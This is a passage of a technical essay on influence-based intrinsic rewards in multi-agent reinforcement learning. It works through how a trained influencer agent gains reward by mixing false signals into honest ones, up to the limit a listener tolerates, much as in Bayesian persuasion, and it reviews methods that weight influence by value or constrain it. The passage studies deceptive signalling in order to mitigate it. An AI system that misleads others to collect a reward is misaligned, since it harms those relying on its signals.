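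Neither finding separates useful signals from noise. In the apple example, the listener follows every signal, yet the influence reward exceeds its average in only 10% of rounds, because red is rare and earns far more than blue. The same happens when the influencer sends red at random one time in ten. Any scheme with one common and one rare signal produces rare influence. The high mutual information in influential moments is also partly a result of selecting those moments by influence reward, which is itself an estimate of mutual information.

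In their other test, they sampled 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds for both games and found that agents influenced more by messages also earned more task reward. The correlation was 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*, with p < 0.001 in both. If these are ordinary linear correlations, differences in influence account for about 45% of the variation in reward in *Cleanup* and 12% in *Harvest*.

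This correlation is evidence against the worst case, in which most influence harms the listeners, because it would then probably have been negative. But it cannot show that the messages caused the higher reward, because the runs differed in other ways. A good learning rate, for example, could produce agents that both respond to others and collect more apples, even if the messages were useless. An agent that is already doing well may also be in places where other agents' messages matter more.

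A positive correlation between influence and reward across runs can also hide noise within a run. Suppose there are three runs of the apple example. In the first, the listener never responds, so influence is 0 and reward is 0.90. In the second, the signals are honest, influence is 0.325, and reward is 1.00. In the third, the influencer adds some false red signals, which raises influence to 0.423 and lowers reward to 0.95. The correlation across the three runs is 0.73, although the extra influence in the third run comes entirely from noise and halves the listener's gain in reward.

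An experiment could test the value of the messages by training one group with real messages and another with scrambled ones, then comparing the listeners' rewards. Cutting the channel after training would not be enough because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages never contained anything useful.

### Noise mixed into an honest signal

The apple example allows an exact test of the argument that listeners are free to ignore useless signals. A listener that learns from its own reward will stop following a coin flip, so the influence reward for sending pure noise drops to zero.

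An influencer can do better by signaling honestly when there is an apple and sometimes sending a false red signal when there is none. The last column below shows how much of the influence reflects the apple rather than noise, measured as the mutual information between the signal and the apple's presence.

| Apple-free rounds with a red signal | Red signals that are correct | Listener's reward if it follows | Influence reward if it follows | Part that reflects the apple |
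|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 in 18 | 67% | 0.95 | 0.423 | 0.230 |
| 1 in 9 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.186 |
| 2 in 9 | 33% | 0.80 | 0.611 | 0.134 |
| 4 in 9 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.075 |

Ignoring the signals earns 0.90 in every row, so the listener has a reason to follow them in the first two rows and to ignore them in the last two. In the middle row, the listener earns the same either way. The influencer sends red in 20% of rounds, and half of those rounds have an apple, so when the signal is red, going and staying are each right half the time.

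At that point the influence reward has risen from 0.325 to 0.500, while the listener's reward has fallen from 1.00 to 0.90, which is what it would earn with no signal. Only 37% of the influence reflects the apple. The influencer can receive almost as much without an exact tie between following and ignoring the signal. If it sends a false red signal in one apple-free round out of ten, the listener earns 0.91 and strictly prefers to follow, and the influencer receives 0.486.

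Being able to ignore signals protects the listener from loss, but it only limits how much noise the influencer can add, because the listener will stop listening once the signals are worth less than silence. Up to that limit, the influencer can take the whole benefit of communication for itself, and the listener can do no better than go along.

Some of this noise would appear even without an influence reward, because learning algorithms try random actions by design. Calvano and colleagues found that a receiver responds more cautiously when it knows the sender sometimes experiments, which can prevent full disclosure even when both sides want it. In the apple example, a listener would do better to ignore an otherwise honest influencer that picked its signal by a fair coin in more than one round in five. A listener that sees false red signals cannot tell whether they come from experimentation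 or from the pursuit of influence.

### Bayesian persuasion

The middle row of the table has the same structure as a well-known example in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) consider a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly. Without evidence, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

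The prosecutor's best design reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. A "guilty" report is then right half the time, which leaves the judge indifferent, and she convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. Persuasion doubles the rate of the action the sender wants, just as false red signals double the listener's trips to the apple patch, from 10% to 20% of rounds.

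The prosecutor wants one particular action, whereas the influencer is rewarded for variation in the listener's actions. That reward peaks when the listener goes half the time, so the influencer would stop adding false signals at that point. If the apple were present with probability p, a free listener would tolerate red signals in at most a fraction 2p of rounds. For an apple that appears at most a quarter of the time, the influencer can therefore eliminate the listener's entire gain from the signals. If the apple appeared 30% of the time, the influencer would reach its maximum reward of 0.693 by sending red in half of all rounds. The listener would still earn 0.8, compared with 0.7 for ignoring the signals and 1 for honest ones.

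Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to its signal in advance and that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Exact indifference is a modeling convenience. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) shows that, under a certain condition, the sender's best achievable result changes little if the receiver's choices are only approximately optimal. The sender can make its recommendations slightly more convincing, as in the version with one false signal in ten.

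Commitment matters more, because a trained influencer has not committed to a signaling policy. At one false signal in nine, sending red in an apple-free round earns 1.609 and sending blue earns 0.223, so learning would push the influencer to send more false signals. The listener would then stop following, and all signals would earn zero. To stay at the limit, the influencer would have to consider how the listener will respond to its whole pattern of signals. Calvano and colleagues conclude that their own sender can only engage in cheap talk, because it ignores how changing its policy for one fact affects its payoffs for others. One in nine is thus an upper limit on steady noise when the listener responds well. A real influencer could stay below that rate, or exceed it and cause the listener to stop following.

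### When the defense fails

Physical actions are the clearest exception, and Jaques and colleagues limit their argument to messages for that reason. In the doorway example, suppose the listener gets a reward of 1 for a safe crossing and 0 for a collision, and waiting to see which door the influencer takes reduces the reward by 0.1. If the influencer always goes left, the listener gets 1. If the influencer chooses at random, the listener gets 0.9 by waiting and an average of 0.5 by not waiting. It will therefore wait, and get 0.1 less than it would with the predictable influencer.

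Messages can also do damage when several agents act on them. The inequality between V and V₀ describes one listener in an environment that does not react. In *Harvest*, a message giving four listeners the location of the last apples on a patch may help whichever gets there first, but if they all go, the patch never recovers and they may all end up with less. Being free to ignore the message does not prevent this, because no listener gains by being the only one to hold back.

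The defense is also weaker when the two agents will not meet again. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that truthful messages may not emerge in one-shot interactions, since the speaker has no future influence to lose. The listener responds out of habit. If it learned to go on red from honest influencers and then meets one that signals by coin flip, it earns 0.5 instead of the 0.9 it could have had, and has no later rounds to correct the mistake.

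A listener that has stopped learning gets no better at ignoring useless signals, however long the interaction lasts. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments in which one self-interested agent sent false messages to a group of cooperative agents, who sent truthful ones. When the cooperative agents could continue training alongside the self-interested agent, they learned to counteract its messages and lost no performance, while it did significantly worse. This directly supports the defense, as long as the listeners keep learning. *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) addresses listeners that have stopped learning. Because such messages can impair a cooperative team's performance, it proposes that each agent model its neighbors from their past actions to protect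 the team after training has ended.

Slow learning leaves a smaller gap. Suppose red signals are right 45% of the time, just under the 50% at which following them becomes worthwhile. To tell 45% from 50% with reasonable confidence, a listener would need to see about 400 red signals, because chance typically shifts the observed share by 2.5 percentage points in a sample that size. That takes about 1,800 rounds, during which the listener loses 0.022 per round compared with staying. An influencer that keeps changing its signals can do more harm. If it alternates long stretches of honesty with long stretches of coin flips, and the listener always responds to the previous stretch, the listener ignores the honest signals and follows the noise. It then earns 0.7 on average, well below what it would earn if the influencer stayed silent. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* finds that a sender can sometimes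 gain much more from a receiver that is still learning than from one that always chooses its best action.

A listener that is indifferent between its options has no reason to ignore a meaningless symbol. If two paths to the same place are equally short, a listener that lets the symbol decide between them loses nothing, and the influencer can earn up to 0.693 each time. This habit could start by accident. A neural network's output usually depends a little on all of its inputs, so some symbols will shift the listener's choice slightly from the beginning. The influence reward favors varying those symbols, and the task reward does not discourage the listener from responding to them. Some learning rules do. The algorithm that Calvano and colleagues study assigns equal probability to actions with equal estimated payoffs, so a listener using it would choose between the paths at random whatever the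 symbol was. An entropy bonus for the listener's actions has a similar effect, though usually a weak one.

Finally, the argument assumes that the listener learns from task reward alone, which is not always the case. In their first experiment, with visible actions, Jaques and colleagues also tried giving the influence reward to the agent whose behavior changed, and reported that this sometimes helped. The best setting for *Cleanup* included this reward, with an influence weight of 0.146 and the Jensen–Shannon measure, but the best setting for *Harvest* did not.

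In the apple example, the listener would accept more noise if it received the bonus at the same weight. It would follow red signals until the influencer sent them in about 13.6% of apple-free rounds, up from 11.1%. Its task reward would then fall to 0.877, lower than with no signal, and its own training would keep it there. With the KL measure, a weight of 0.58 would be enough to make even coin flips worth following. Jaques and colleagues left the listener's bonus out of the communication experiment because it rules out training each agent independently, so the listeners there had no such reason to respond to noise.

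## The case for weighting influence by task reward

A listener that can ignore signals limits how much noise an influencer can usefully add, but the influencer still gains by adding noise up to that limit. Another approach leaves the listener unchanged and alters the influencer's reward, so that influence is rewarded mainly when the task goes well. The simplest way is to adjust the two weights in r = αe + βc. More elaborate methods multiply influence by an estimate of its value, or sort past play by how well it turned out.

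### The ratio of the two weights

Suppose the influencer in the apple example shares the listener's payoff, so its task reward e is 1 when the listener chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. The listener follows the signals, and the influencer starts out honest. Because the influencer sends red one time in ten, it gets an influence reward of ln 10 = 2.303 for red and ln (10/9) = 0.105 for blue.

When there is an apple, red earns more of both rewards, so the influencer has no reason to send blue. When there is none, an honest blue earns α + 0.105β and a false red earns 2.303β. Honesty pays at least as well when

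α ≥ β (ln 10 − ln (10/9)) = β ln 9, that is, when β/α ≤ 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.455.

The same threshold applies to whole policies. If the influencer sends red in a share R of all rounds, its expected influence reward is the entropy of the signal, which rises with R at the rate ln ((1 − R)/R). This rate is ln 9 when R is 0.1 and falls as R grows, so if the first false red does not increase total reward, no later one does. Above the threshold, the influencer adds false reds until the rate drops to α/β, at R = 1/(1 + exp(α/β)).

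| Ratio β/α | Apple-free rounds with a red signal | Listener's reward if it follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.455 or less | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.1% | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 6.5% | 0.94 |
| 0.721 | 11.1% | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 18.8% | 0.83 |
| 2.00 | 30.8% | 0.72 |

When the ratio is between 0.455 and 0.721, the influencer adds noise and the listener keeps following its signals. At 0.721, the listener earns no more than it would by ignoring them. Above 0.721, an influencer that assumes the listener will keep following adds too much noise, and the listener starts ignoring the signals.

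The threshold depends on how rare the apple is and on the influencer's stake. If an apple is present with probability p, the threshold is 1/ln((1 − p)/p). It is 1.18 for an apple that appears 30% of the time, 0.218 for one that appears 1% of the time and 0.145 for one that appears 0.1% of the time, so an honest signal can withstand less influence reward when the event is rarer. The threshold also shrinks in proportion to the influencer's stake. If a false alarm reduced the influencer's reward by 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio would have to stay below 0.0455 for an apple that appears 10% of the time.

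All these figures weight the alternative signals from the listener's point of view. If the weights come from the influencer's point of view, no ratio is entirely safe, because only errors earn much influence reward. The influencer then does best to send the wrong signal with probability 1/(1 + exp(α/β)) in every round. At a ratio of 0.1, that is about one round in 22,000. At 0.455, it is one in ten, so a red signal is right only half the time and the listener loses its whole gain.

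A ratio can only help if the influencer's task reward depends on what the listener does. If that reward is the same whatever the listener chooses, αe adds the same amount to the reward for every signal, and the influencer prefers noise at any β above zero, however large α is. If the influencer gains when the listener makes a mistake, raising α makes the problem worse. *Cleanup* and *Harvest* come close to these cases because each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects. A message that gets another agent to clean the river helps its sender, but the benefit comes later and goes to everyone in the field. In *Harvest*, a sender could gain by drawing others away from a good patch.

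Below the threshold, the influencer's best policy is the same honest one with or without the bonus. Any benefit must come during learning, when the bonus gives the influencer a reason to signal before the listener has learned to respond.

### The weights that worked in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues ran a random search over training settings and reported the influence weight that gave the best result for each version of their reward.

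| Version | Best β, *Cleanup* | Collective reward | Best β, *Harvest* | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible actions | 0.146 | 190 | 0.224 | 1,073 |
| Messages | 2.752 | 166 | 4.825 | 951 |
| Model of other agents | 0.620 | 392 | 2.521 | 588 |

In every row the best weight for *Harvest* is 1.5 to 4 times the best weight for *Cleanup*. Some of the differences come from the units. The version with visible actions used Jensen–Shannon divergence in *Cleanup* and pointwise mutual information in *Harvest*, while the other versions used KL divergence. A copied coin flip scores about three times as much under KL as under Jensen–Shannon, so the same β can have very different effects. The influence reward is also a sum over listeners, and the number of listeners differs. With visible actions, the best setting had one influencer and four listeners in *Cleanup*, but three influencers and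 two listeners in *Harvest*.

The effect of an influence weight also depends on the task reward. A weight that is modest beside a steady supply of apples can dominate when apples are scarce, and how much task reward an agent loses by misleading another depends on the map, the number of agents and what they can see. For messages in *Harvest*, α was 1, so the ratio was 4.825, more than ten times the threshold in the apple example. In *Cleanup*, α was 0 and the ratio was infinite. These comparisons are loose because an agent in *Harvest* does not lose exactly 1 by sending a false message. It probably loses less, which would make the true threshold even lower.

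The search also selected weights for collective reward rather than honesty, so it could have picked ones that helped agents start learning at all, even if they left some noise in the signals. Jaques and colleagues caution that whether influence leads to cooperation may depend on the task and on tuning the trade-off between the two rewards. They also show that the five best settings for each experiment still beat the comparison agents on average. This is good evidence that the benefit does not depend on one exact value within a game, but it does not show that a value found in one game will work in another.

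Their schedule raises β linearly over a set number of steps, with lengths from 20 to 350 million covered in the search. In the apple example, such a schedule only postpones the noise. If β rises from zero to equal α over 100 million steps and the influencer keeps adjusting to the current weight, the signals stay honest for the first 45.5 million. At 72.1 million they become worthless to the listener, which may be slow to change after long experience of reliable red signals. Lowering β toward zero late in training would be safer here, since the bonus could help establish a code and the task reward would then determine which signals were worth sending.

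### Multiplying influence by its value

A fixed ratio gives useful and useless influence the same weight. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two, comparing a reward for influence alone, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), with one that accounts for the influence's value, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI).

Agent 1 is the influencer and agent 2 is the listener. Each has a state s, such as its position, and an action a. The listener's next state is s₂′.

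EITI reward = ln [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

The numerator is the probability of what happened to the listener, given the states and actions of both agents. The denominator is the probability of the same outcome given only the listener's state and action, averaged over the influencer's possible states and actions. The logarithm is positive when the influencer made the outcome more likely and zero when it made no difference. Its average is a mutual information. The influencer's total reward at each step is r + u₁ + β × (EITI reward), where r is the team's task reward and u₁ is a curiosity bonus that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often.

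Suppose a listener keeps walking toward a closed door, and the influencer stands on the switch that opens it one time in ten. The EITI reward is ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 when the door opens and 0.105 when it stays shut, for an average of 0.325. These figures match those for honest signals in the apple example, and the reward has the same weakness, because standing on the switch at random half the time would earn 0.693 on average, while always standing on it would earn nothing.

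EDTI keeps the two probabilities and adds a value:

EDTI reward = u₂ + γ [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] V₂(s₁′, s₂′)

Here u₂ is the listener's curiosity bonus, which the influencer now shares, and γ is the discount factor. The term in brackets measures influence. It is 0 when the influencer made no difference, 0.9 when the door in the example opens and 0.1 when it stays shut, and it cannot exceed 1. V₂ is the total future reward, from the task and curiosity, that the listener can expect from the position it has reached. Opening the door adds nothing if it leads to an empty room where V₂ is 0, and adds 90γ if V₂ is 100 on the other side.

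The bracket is meant to credit the influencer only for its own contribution. Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the listener's bonus and expected value without the bracket. They found that this signal was noisy and confused the influencer, because it included the effects of the listener's own exploration.

Unlike the reward in Jaques and colleagues' work, EITI and EDTI hold the listener's action fixed. A message that only changes which action the listener chooses, including a misleading one, therefore gets no direct reward. A physical change to the action's outcome, such as an opened door or a blocked path, can be rewarded, so EITI still rewards disruption.

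Wang and colleagues tested the two rewards in grid mazes with five random seeds. In the simplest maze, two agents had to get from one room to another through a door that stayed open only while an agent stood on one of two switches. The team earned a reward of 1,000 when both were through. Agents trained with either reward learned to do this, but agents trained with some other methods did not, including those trained with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues combined with curiosity.

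The second maze, called secret-room, was designed to include pointless influence. A switch on the left opened the doors to three rooms on the right, and each of those rooms had a switch for its own door. The team earned its reward only in the upper right room. One agent could therefore affect the other through six switch-door pairs, but only the two that opened the upper right room mattered. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still gave the three doors equal weight, while EDTI clearly picked out the two useful pairs and earned more reward.

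EITI did better than EDTI in tasks where every point of interaction led toward the task reward, partly because its influence reward became useful sooner. In the first maze, the EITI reward highlighted the switches and the door within 100 updates, whereas EDTI took up to 2,100 because it had to wait for V₂ to become informative. EDTI's reward was also noisy at first in secret-room. Before the agents have found any task reward, V₂ consists mostly of curiosity, so an unexplored dead end can seem as promising as the right room. The curiosity bonus fades with repeated visits, much like a built-in falling schedule, and the task reward then distinguishes the doors.

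Curiosity can also bring back the noise problem. Rewards for surprise are open to the noisy TV problem: *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that they keep rewarding an agent for leaving a random display active even when the agent already knows how random it is. The bonus in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which falls as 1/√N with the number of visits N, has a milder form of this weakness. An agent that sees the same state 400 times collects a total of 38.6 (with a scale of 1), but one that sees four states 100 times each collects 74.4. An influencer that randomly pushes a listener among four places would therefore nearly double the listener's bonus compared with leaving it in one, and EDTI would give the influencer part of that gain. The advantage at each step shrinks over time because the bonus keeps falling.

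### Value as a multiplier

Even when V₂ is accurate, EDTI also has the problem that it multiplies influence by the value of the listener's position, not by how much better that position is than the alternative. This matters in a version of the apple example where the influencer works a gate instead of a signal. The listener walks toward the gate every round and reaches the patch only if the gate is open. The influencer shares the listener's payoff, and an honest influencer opens the gate only when there is an apple. For simplicity, γ is 1 and curiosity plays no part.

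If V₂ is 1 after a right outcome and 0 after a wrong one, EDTI works at any weight β. In a round without an apple, opening the gate earns nothing, and keeping it shut earns the task reward of 1 plus 0.1β. Under EITI, opening it would earn 2.303β, so the threshold of 0.455 still applies to EITI.

But V₂ includes all the reward the listener expects later, most of which would come whatever happened this round. Suppose this adds 10 to the value of both outcomes. Opening the gate for no reason now earns 0.9 × 10β = 9β, and keeping it shut earns 1 + 0.1 × 11β = 1 + 1.1β. The needless opening earns more reward once β exceeds 0.127, a stricter limit than the one for EITI. A large background value makes the multiplier almost the same for every outcome, so the influence reward again depends mainly on how rare the outcome is.

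In three of Wang and colleagues' five tasks, the team earned one large reward for succeeding and nothing before that, so a useless position had little task value. In the other two, agents could hunt a beast for a large reward but also collect small treasures throughout the episode, so even a useless position could have some task value. The same would be true in *Harvest*, where agents pick apples all the time. Wang and colleagues also had to set the weights by hand for each task. The weight on the probability ratio in EITI was 10 in four tasks and 100 in the fifth, in which two agents push a heavy box together. The weight on curiosity in the value term ranged from 1 to 100.

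### Sorting past play by its results

In *PMIC*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) judge coordination by the outcome of whole episodes. They argue that high mutual information between agents shows only that their behavior is coordinated, and agents can coordinate on a poor plan as well as a good one. In their example, a rescue game, two agents each try to catch one of three animals, A, B or C. An agent that catches an animal can hold it briefly while it waits for the other. Both receive the same reward at the end, and N means that an agent has caught nothing.

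| | A | B | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −30 |
| **B** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −30 |
| **C** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| **N** | −30 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The best result is for both agents to rescue A. But at the start of training, when a partner may do anything, C is the safe choice. Against a partner that picks among the four outcomes at random, C earns 2.75 on average and every other choice loses at least 6.75. Two agents that both go for C can improve step by step, since they get 6 if one switches to B and 7 if the other follows. The improvement stops there because they both lose 30 if one goes for A while the other goes for B, so switching to A is better only if the partner already chooses A more than 47% of the time.

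Mutual information does not help the agents move from B to A. If they always rescue A together, they earn 11, but the mutual information between their choices is zero because those choices never vary. If they rescue B together half the time and C together the other half, they earn 6 on average and their mutual information is 0.693.

Li and colleagues compared their method, PMIC, with two that maximize mutual information. VM3-AC maximizes it between the actions of each pair of agents, and SIC maximizes it between the agents' behavior and a random variable they all share. Over 10,000 test episodes from ten seeds, both settled on inferior targets more often than PMIC did. As VM3-AC and SIC measure it, the correlation between agents could even be higher for rescuing B or C, the inferior targets, than for rescuing A.

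PMIC measures the mutual information between the environment's full state, s, and the agents' joint action, u. It keeps two stores of past episodes. An episode goes into the positive store if its return is higher than both the recent average and the lowest return already in that store. All others go into the negative store, where new episodes replace the oldest. When the positive store is full, a better episode replaces the worst one, so the store's quality can only rise.

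Two neural networks then estimate the mutual information. The network that learns from the positive store gives a lower bound, I⁺, which is safe to maximize because the true value is at least as high. The network that learns from the negative store gives an upper bound, I⁻, which is safe to minimize for the opposite reason. At each step the agents receive

r + w⁺ I⁺(s; u) − w⁻ I⁻(s; u),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are weights. Behavior that resembles good episodes brings a bonus, and behavior that resembles poor ones brings a penalty.

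In the apple example, this choice of variables removes some of the noise. If the state is whether there is an apple and the joint action is the signal plus the listener's move, honest signals score 0.325 and signals chosen by coin flip score 0, because the coin has nothing to do with the apple. But erratic movement can still score. Once the influencer in the doorway example has moved, its position is part of the state, and a listener that steers around it makes the joint action depend on the state. The measure does not separate this from useful coordination, so whether erratic movement is rewarded depends on how PMIC sorts the episodes.

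Several experiments support the sorting. Li and colleagues trained the positive estimator only on episodes in which both agents rescued C, and new agents that learned from it settled on C. When they trained it on episodes with A, new agents quickly learned to rescue A. In another test, agents were stuck on an inferior target, and the reward rose after the researchers began minimizing mutual information at 2 million steps. Replacing the two stores with a single ordinary one removed the useful guidance.

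On the broader benchmarks, PMIC performed best in all six tasks in a set of simple particle worlds and in two robot-control tasks, with ten seeds each. On six maps of the combat game *StarCraft II*, with five seeds, adding PMIC to RODE, then the strongest method, made it learn faster and perform better. In the hardest predator–prey task, with 24 predators, only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to cooperate, and VM3-AC took three times as long. Li and colleagues present these results as learning curves without a table of final scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead. In a six-agent robot task, PMIC needed 31.0 seconds of computing time per 1,000 steps, compared with 24.4 for the method it extends and 182.6 for VM3-AC.

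The weights again needed tuning. Performance fell when either was too large or too small, and the best pair differed between tasks. In the rescue game, w⁻ was 100 times w⁺, while in a two-agent robot task w⁺ was 1,000 times w⁻. Li and colleagues list the need for tuning as a limitation of the method, along with the lack of a theoretical guarantee and their simple way of separating good episodes from bad.

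That last limit is the most serious for noise. Suppose the listener in the apple example earned 1 for each apple it found and lost 0.1 for each wasted trip. In an episode of 50 rounds, the number of apples typically varies by about 2 from the average of 5, which changes the return as much as 20 wasted trips would. Sorting episodes by return would then sort them mostly by luck, and many false red signals would end up in the positive store. Li and colleagues had a related problem in the robot tasks, where a high-scoring episode could contain poor stretches, so they switched to sorting 50-step pieces.

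### When the team's reward is a poor guide

In all three methods, the influencer's incentive depends on a reward that the listener shares. Wang et al. and Li et al. study fully cooperative teams, in which every agent receives the same task reward, and train them with information from all agents. The agents in Jaques et al. receive separate rewards and never see one another's. To apply EDTI or PMIC to *Cleanup*, a designer would have to combine those rewards into a team reward, and the result would depend on how they were combined.

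Weighting influence by the sum of all agents' rewards, the obvious choice, would reward an influencer for keeping one agent at the river while the others eat. Jaques and colleagues found this kind of inequality in a separate experiment, where they trained agents on their own reward plus a fraction of everyone else's. The best fraction was 0.85 in both games, and collective reward rose. But in every *Cleanup* solution with a collective reward above 20, at least one agent had a reward of zero or less, and some agents never received any reward.

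*Harvest* is an even clearer case. Jaques and colleagues found that collective reward could be very high when one agent failed to learn and never collected an apple, because fewer agents were left to exhaust the patches. They excluded those runs from their results. A reward that multiplied influence by collective reward would favor an influencer that permanently drove one agent away from the apples. Both the influence and the team's return would be high, and PMIC would put the episode in its positive store.

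They also tried a correction when evaluating their agents, multiplying the collective reward by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when all earn the same. If four of five agents earn equal amounts and the fifth earns nothing, G is 0.2. Excluding one of five equal earners would therefore still raise the corrected score if it increased the total by more than 25%. The correction also addresses only inequality, and a reward can have other flaws. If a task reward omits some harm to the listener, an influencer trained on it has no reason to avoid that harm.

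### Later methods

*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas for agents that communicate by symbols. The first of the three parts of its general reward is the plain influence reward. The second multiplies influence by the reward the influenced agent receives, including a curiosity bonus. The third, like EDTI, measures the change in that agent's expected future reward.

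They also change the influence calculation to compare the listener's response with its average response to the other symbols the influencer could have sent, weighted equally, so rare signals no longer get a higher score. Suppose the listener in the apple example goes 95% of the time after red and 5% of the time after blue. Either signal has an influence of 2.650, however often the influencer sends it. Multiplied by the listener's reward, honest signals earn 2.52 on average, a constant blue earns 2.28 and a coin flip earns 1.33. The ranking is now correct, but a constant blue still earns most of the reward that honest signals do, even though it tells the listener nothing.

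In the test game, four agents each choose between consuming items for an immediate reward and exploring, which raises production for everyone later. Agents with any of the three parts earned more than agents with curiosity alone, and those with the second part earned the most and varied the least between runs. The plain influence reward still produced the most exploration, which Kölle and colleagues call somewhat unexpected.

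This is weak evidence on noise because it comes from three seeds on one small task, and a failed attempt to explore carried no penalty, so a misled listener lost little. Kölle and colleagues measured returns and exploration but not what the messages conveyed. They also reused the weights that Jaques and colleagues had found best for *Cleanup*, an influence weight of 2.752 for messages and a task weight of 0, without searching for weights suited to the new game.

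*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) reuses PMIC's pair of estimators but sorts messages by whether they arrived intact. The team gets a bonus when behavior depends on intact messages and a penalty when it depends on corrupted ones. This suits the paper's goal of robustness to unreliable links, and it reports good results on several benchmarks with simulated message loss. However, the method does not address a sender that produces the noise itself. A coin flip that arrives intact counts as a good message, so the team gets the full bonus when a listener follows it, and this is worthwhile as long as the bonus outweighs the loss in task reward.

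*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) maximizes the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions, to help teammates coordinate with it. The measure does not include the value of those actions, so a message that accurately announces a random move scores as well as one that announces an equally unpredictable but useful move.

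*Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of each agent's exploration bonus according to how steady that bonus has been. The bonus is for reaching unfamiliar states, and an agent stuck near obstacles tends to receive small, erratic amounts, so unsteadiness is a sensible warning sign there. The same test would fail for influence rewards because it would favor noise. In the apple example, the coin flip earns exactly 0.693 in every round, while honest signals earn 0.105 in most rounds and 2.303 in a few, with a standard deviation of 0.659, twice their average.

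## The case for requiring that the listener benefits

When the agents' interests differ, a listener's mistake may not lower the influencer's task reward, and training the influencer on the two agents' combined reward does not reliably help. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) train agents on a standard economics example of this problem in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A professor writes recommendation letters for students to a company, which decides whom to hire but cannot judge the students itself. One student in three is strong. The company earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for hiring nobody. The professor, who is the influencer, earns 1 for every hire.

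| Professor's letters | Professor's average reward | Company's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No letters, so no hires | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and just under half of the weak ones | just under 2/3 | just above 0 | 2/3 |
| Recommend everyone, and the company hires everyone | 1 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The professor gets more reward by exaggerating, so giving that reward more weight makes the letters worse. The sum of the professor's and the company's rewards is the same in every row with hires, because each weak hire adds 1 to the professor's reward and subtracts 1 from the company's. A professor trained on the sum would have no reason to prefer honest letters, and adding even a tiny influence reward would make exaggerated letters score higher. The influence reward peaks when the company hires half of all students, which happens if the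 professor also recommends a quarter of the weak students. The company's average reward would then be 1/6, half of what it gets from honest letters.

Researchers have tried four ways of making training account for the listener's interests: limiting the influencer to signals worth following, rewarding it according to how well the listener does, rewarding it for increasing the listener's control over its own future, and training the listener to resist bad advice.

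### The obedience constraint

Suppose each signal recommends an action. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x, which only the influencer sees, and let φ(a | x) be the probability that the influencer recommends action a in that situation. The listener earns u(a, x) if it takes action a. When it receives a recommendation of a, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each situation:

P(x | a) = P(x) φ(a | x) / P(a),

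where P(a) is how often the influencer recommends a overall. The listener does best by following the recommendation if no other action a′ has a higher expected reward:

Σ P(x | a) u(a, x) ≥ Σ P(x | a) u(a′, x), with both sums running over the situations x.

Multiplying both sides by P(a) and moving everything to the left gives the obedience constraint:

Σ P(x) φ(a | x) [u(a, x) − u(a′, x)] ≥ 0, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′.

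The left side is a weighted sum of the influencer's signaling probabilities. A designer who knows P and both agents' rewards can therefore use linear programming to find the signals that are best for the influencer among those the listener should follow.

In the apple example, red recommends going to the patch and blue recommends staying. Suppose the influencer sends red for every apple and in a fraction f of the rounds without one. The constraint for red is 0.1 × (1 − 0) + 0.9f × (0 − 1) ≥ 0, so f can be at most 1/9. Blue always meets its constraint, because there is never an apple after blue. Setting f to 1/9 gives the noise-mixed signal, which leaves a free listener indifferent between following red and staying.

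The quantity 0.1 − 0.9f is also the listener's gain over having no signal. The listener always stays without a signal and also stays after blue, so following the signals changes its reward only when it sees red.

| Influencer's signals | Influence reward if the listener follows | Listener's gain over no signal | Meets the obedience constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.325 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Honest, plus a false red in 1 of 18 apple-free rounds | 0.423 | +0.05 | Yes |
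| Honest, plus a false red in 1 of 9 apple-free rounds | 0.500 | 0 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Red at random, one time in ten | 0.325 | −0.08 | No |
| Coin flip | 0.693 | −0.40 | No |

The constraint rules out the two signals that harm the listener, but it doesn't distinguish a gain of 0 from a gain of 0.1. An influencer that maximizes influence reward within the constraint will choose the noise-mixed signal, which earns it 0.500 instead of 0.325. If its reward were the listener's gain, it would earn the most from honest signals and nothing from the noise-mixed signal.

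### Obedience constraints in training

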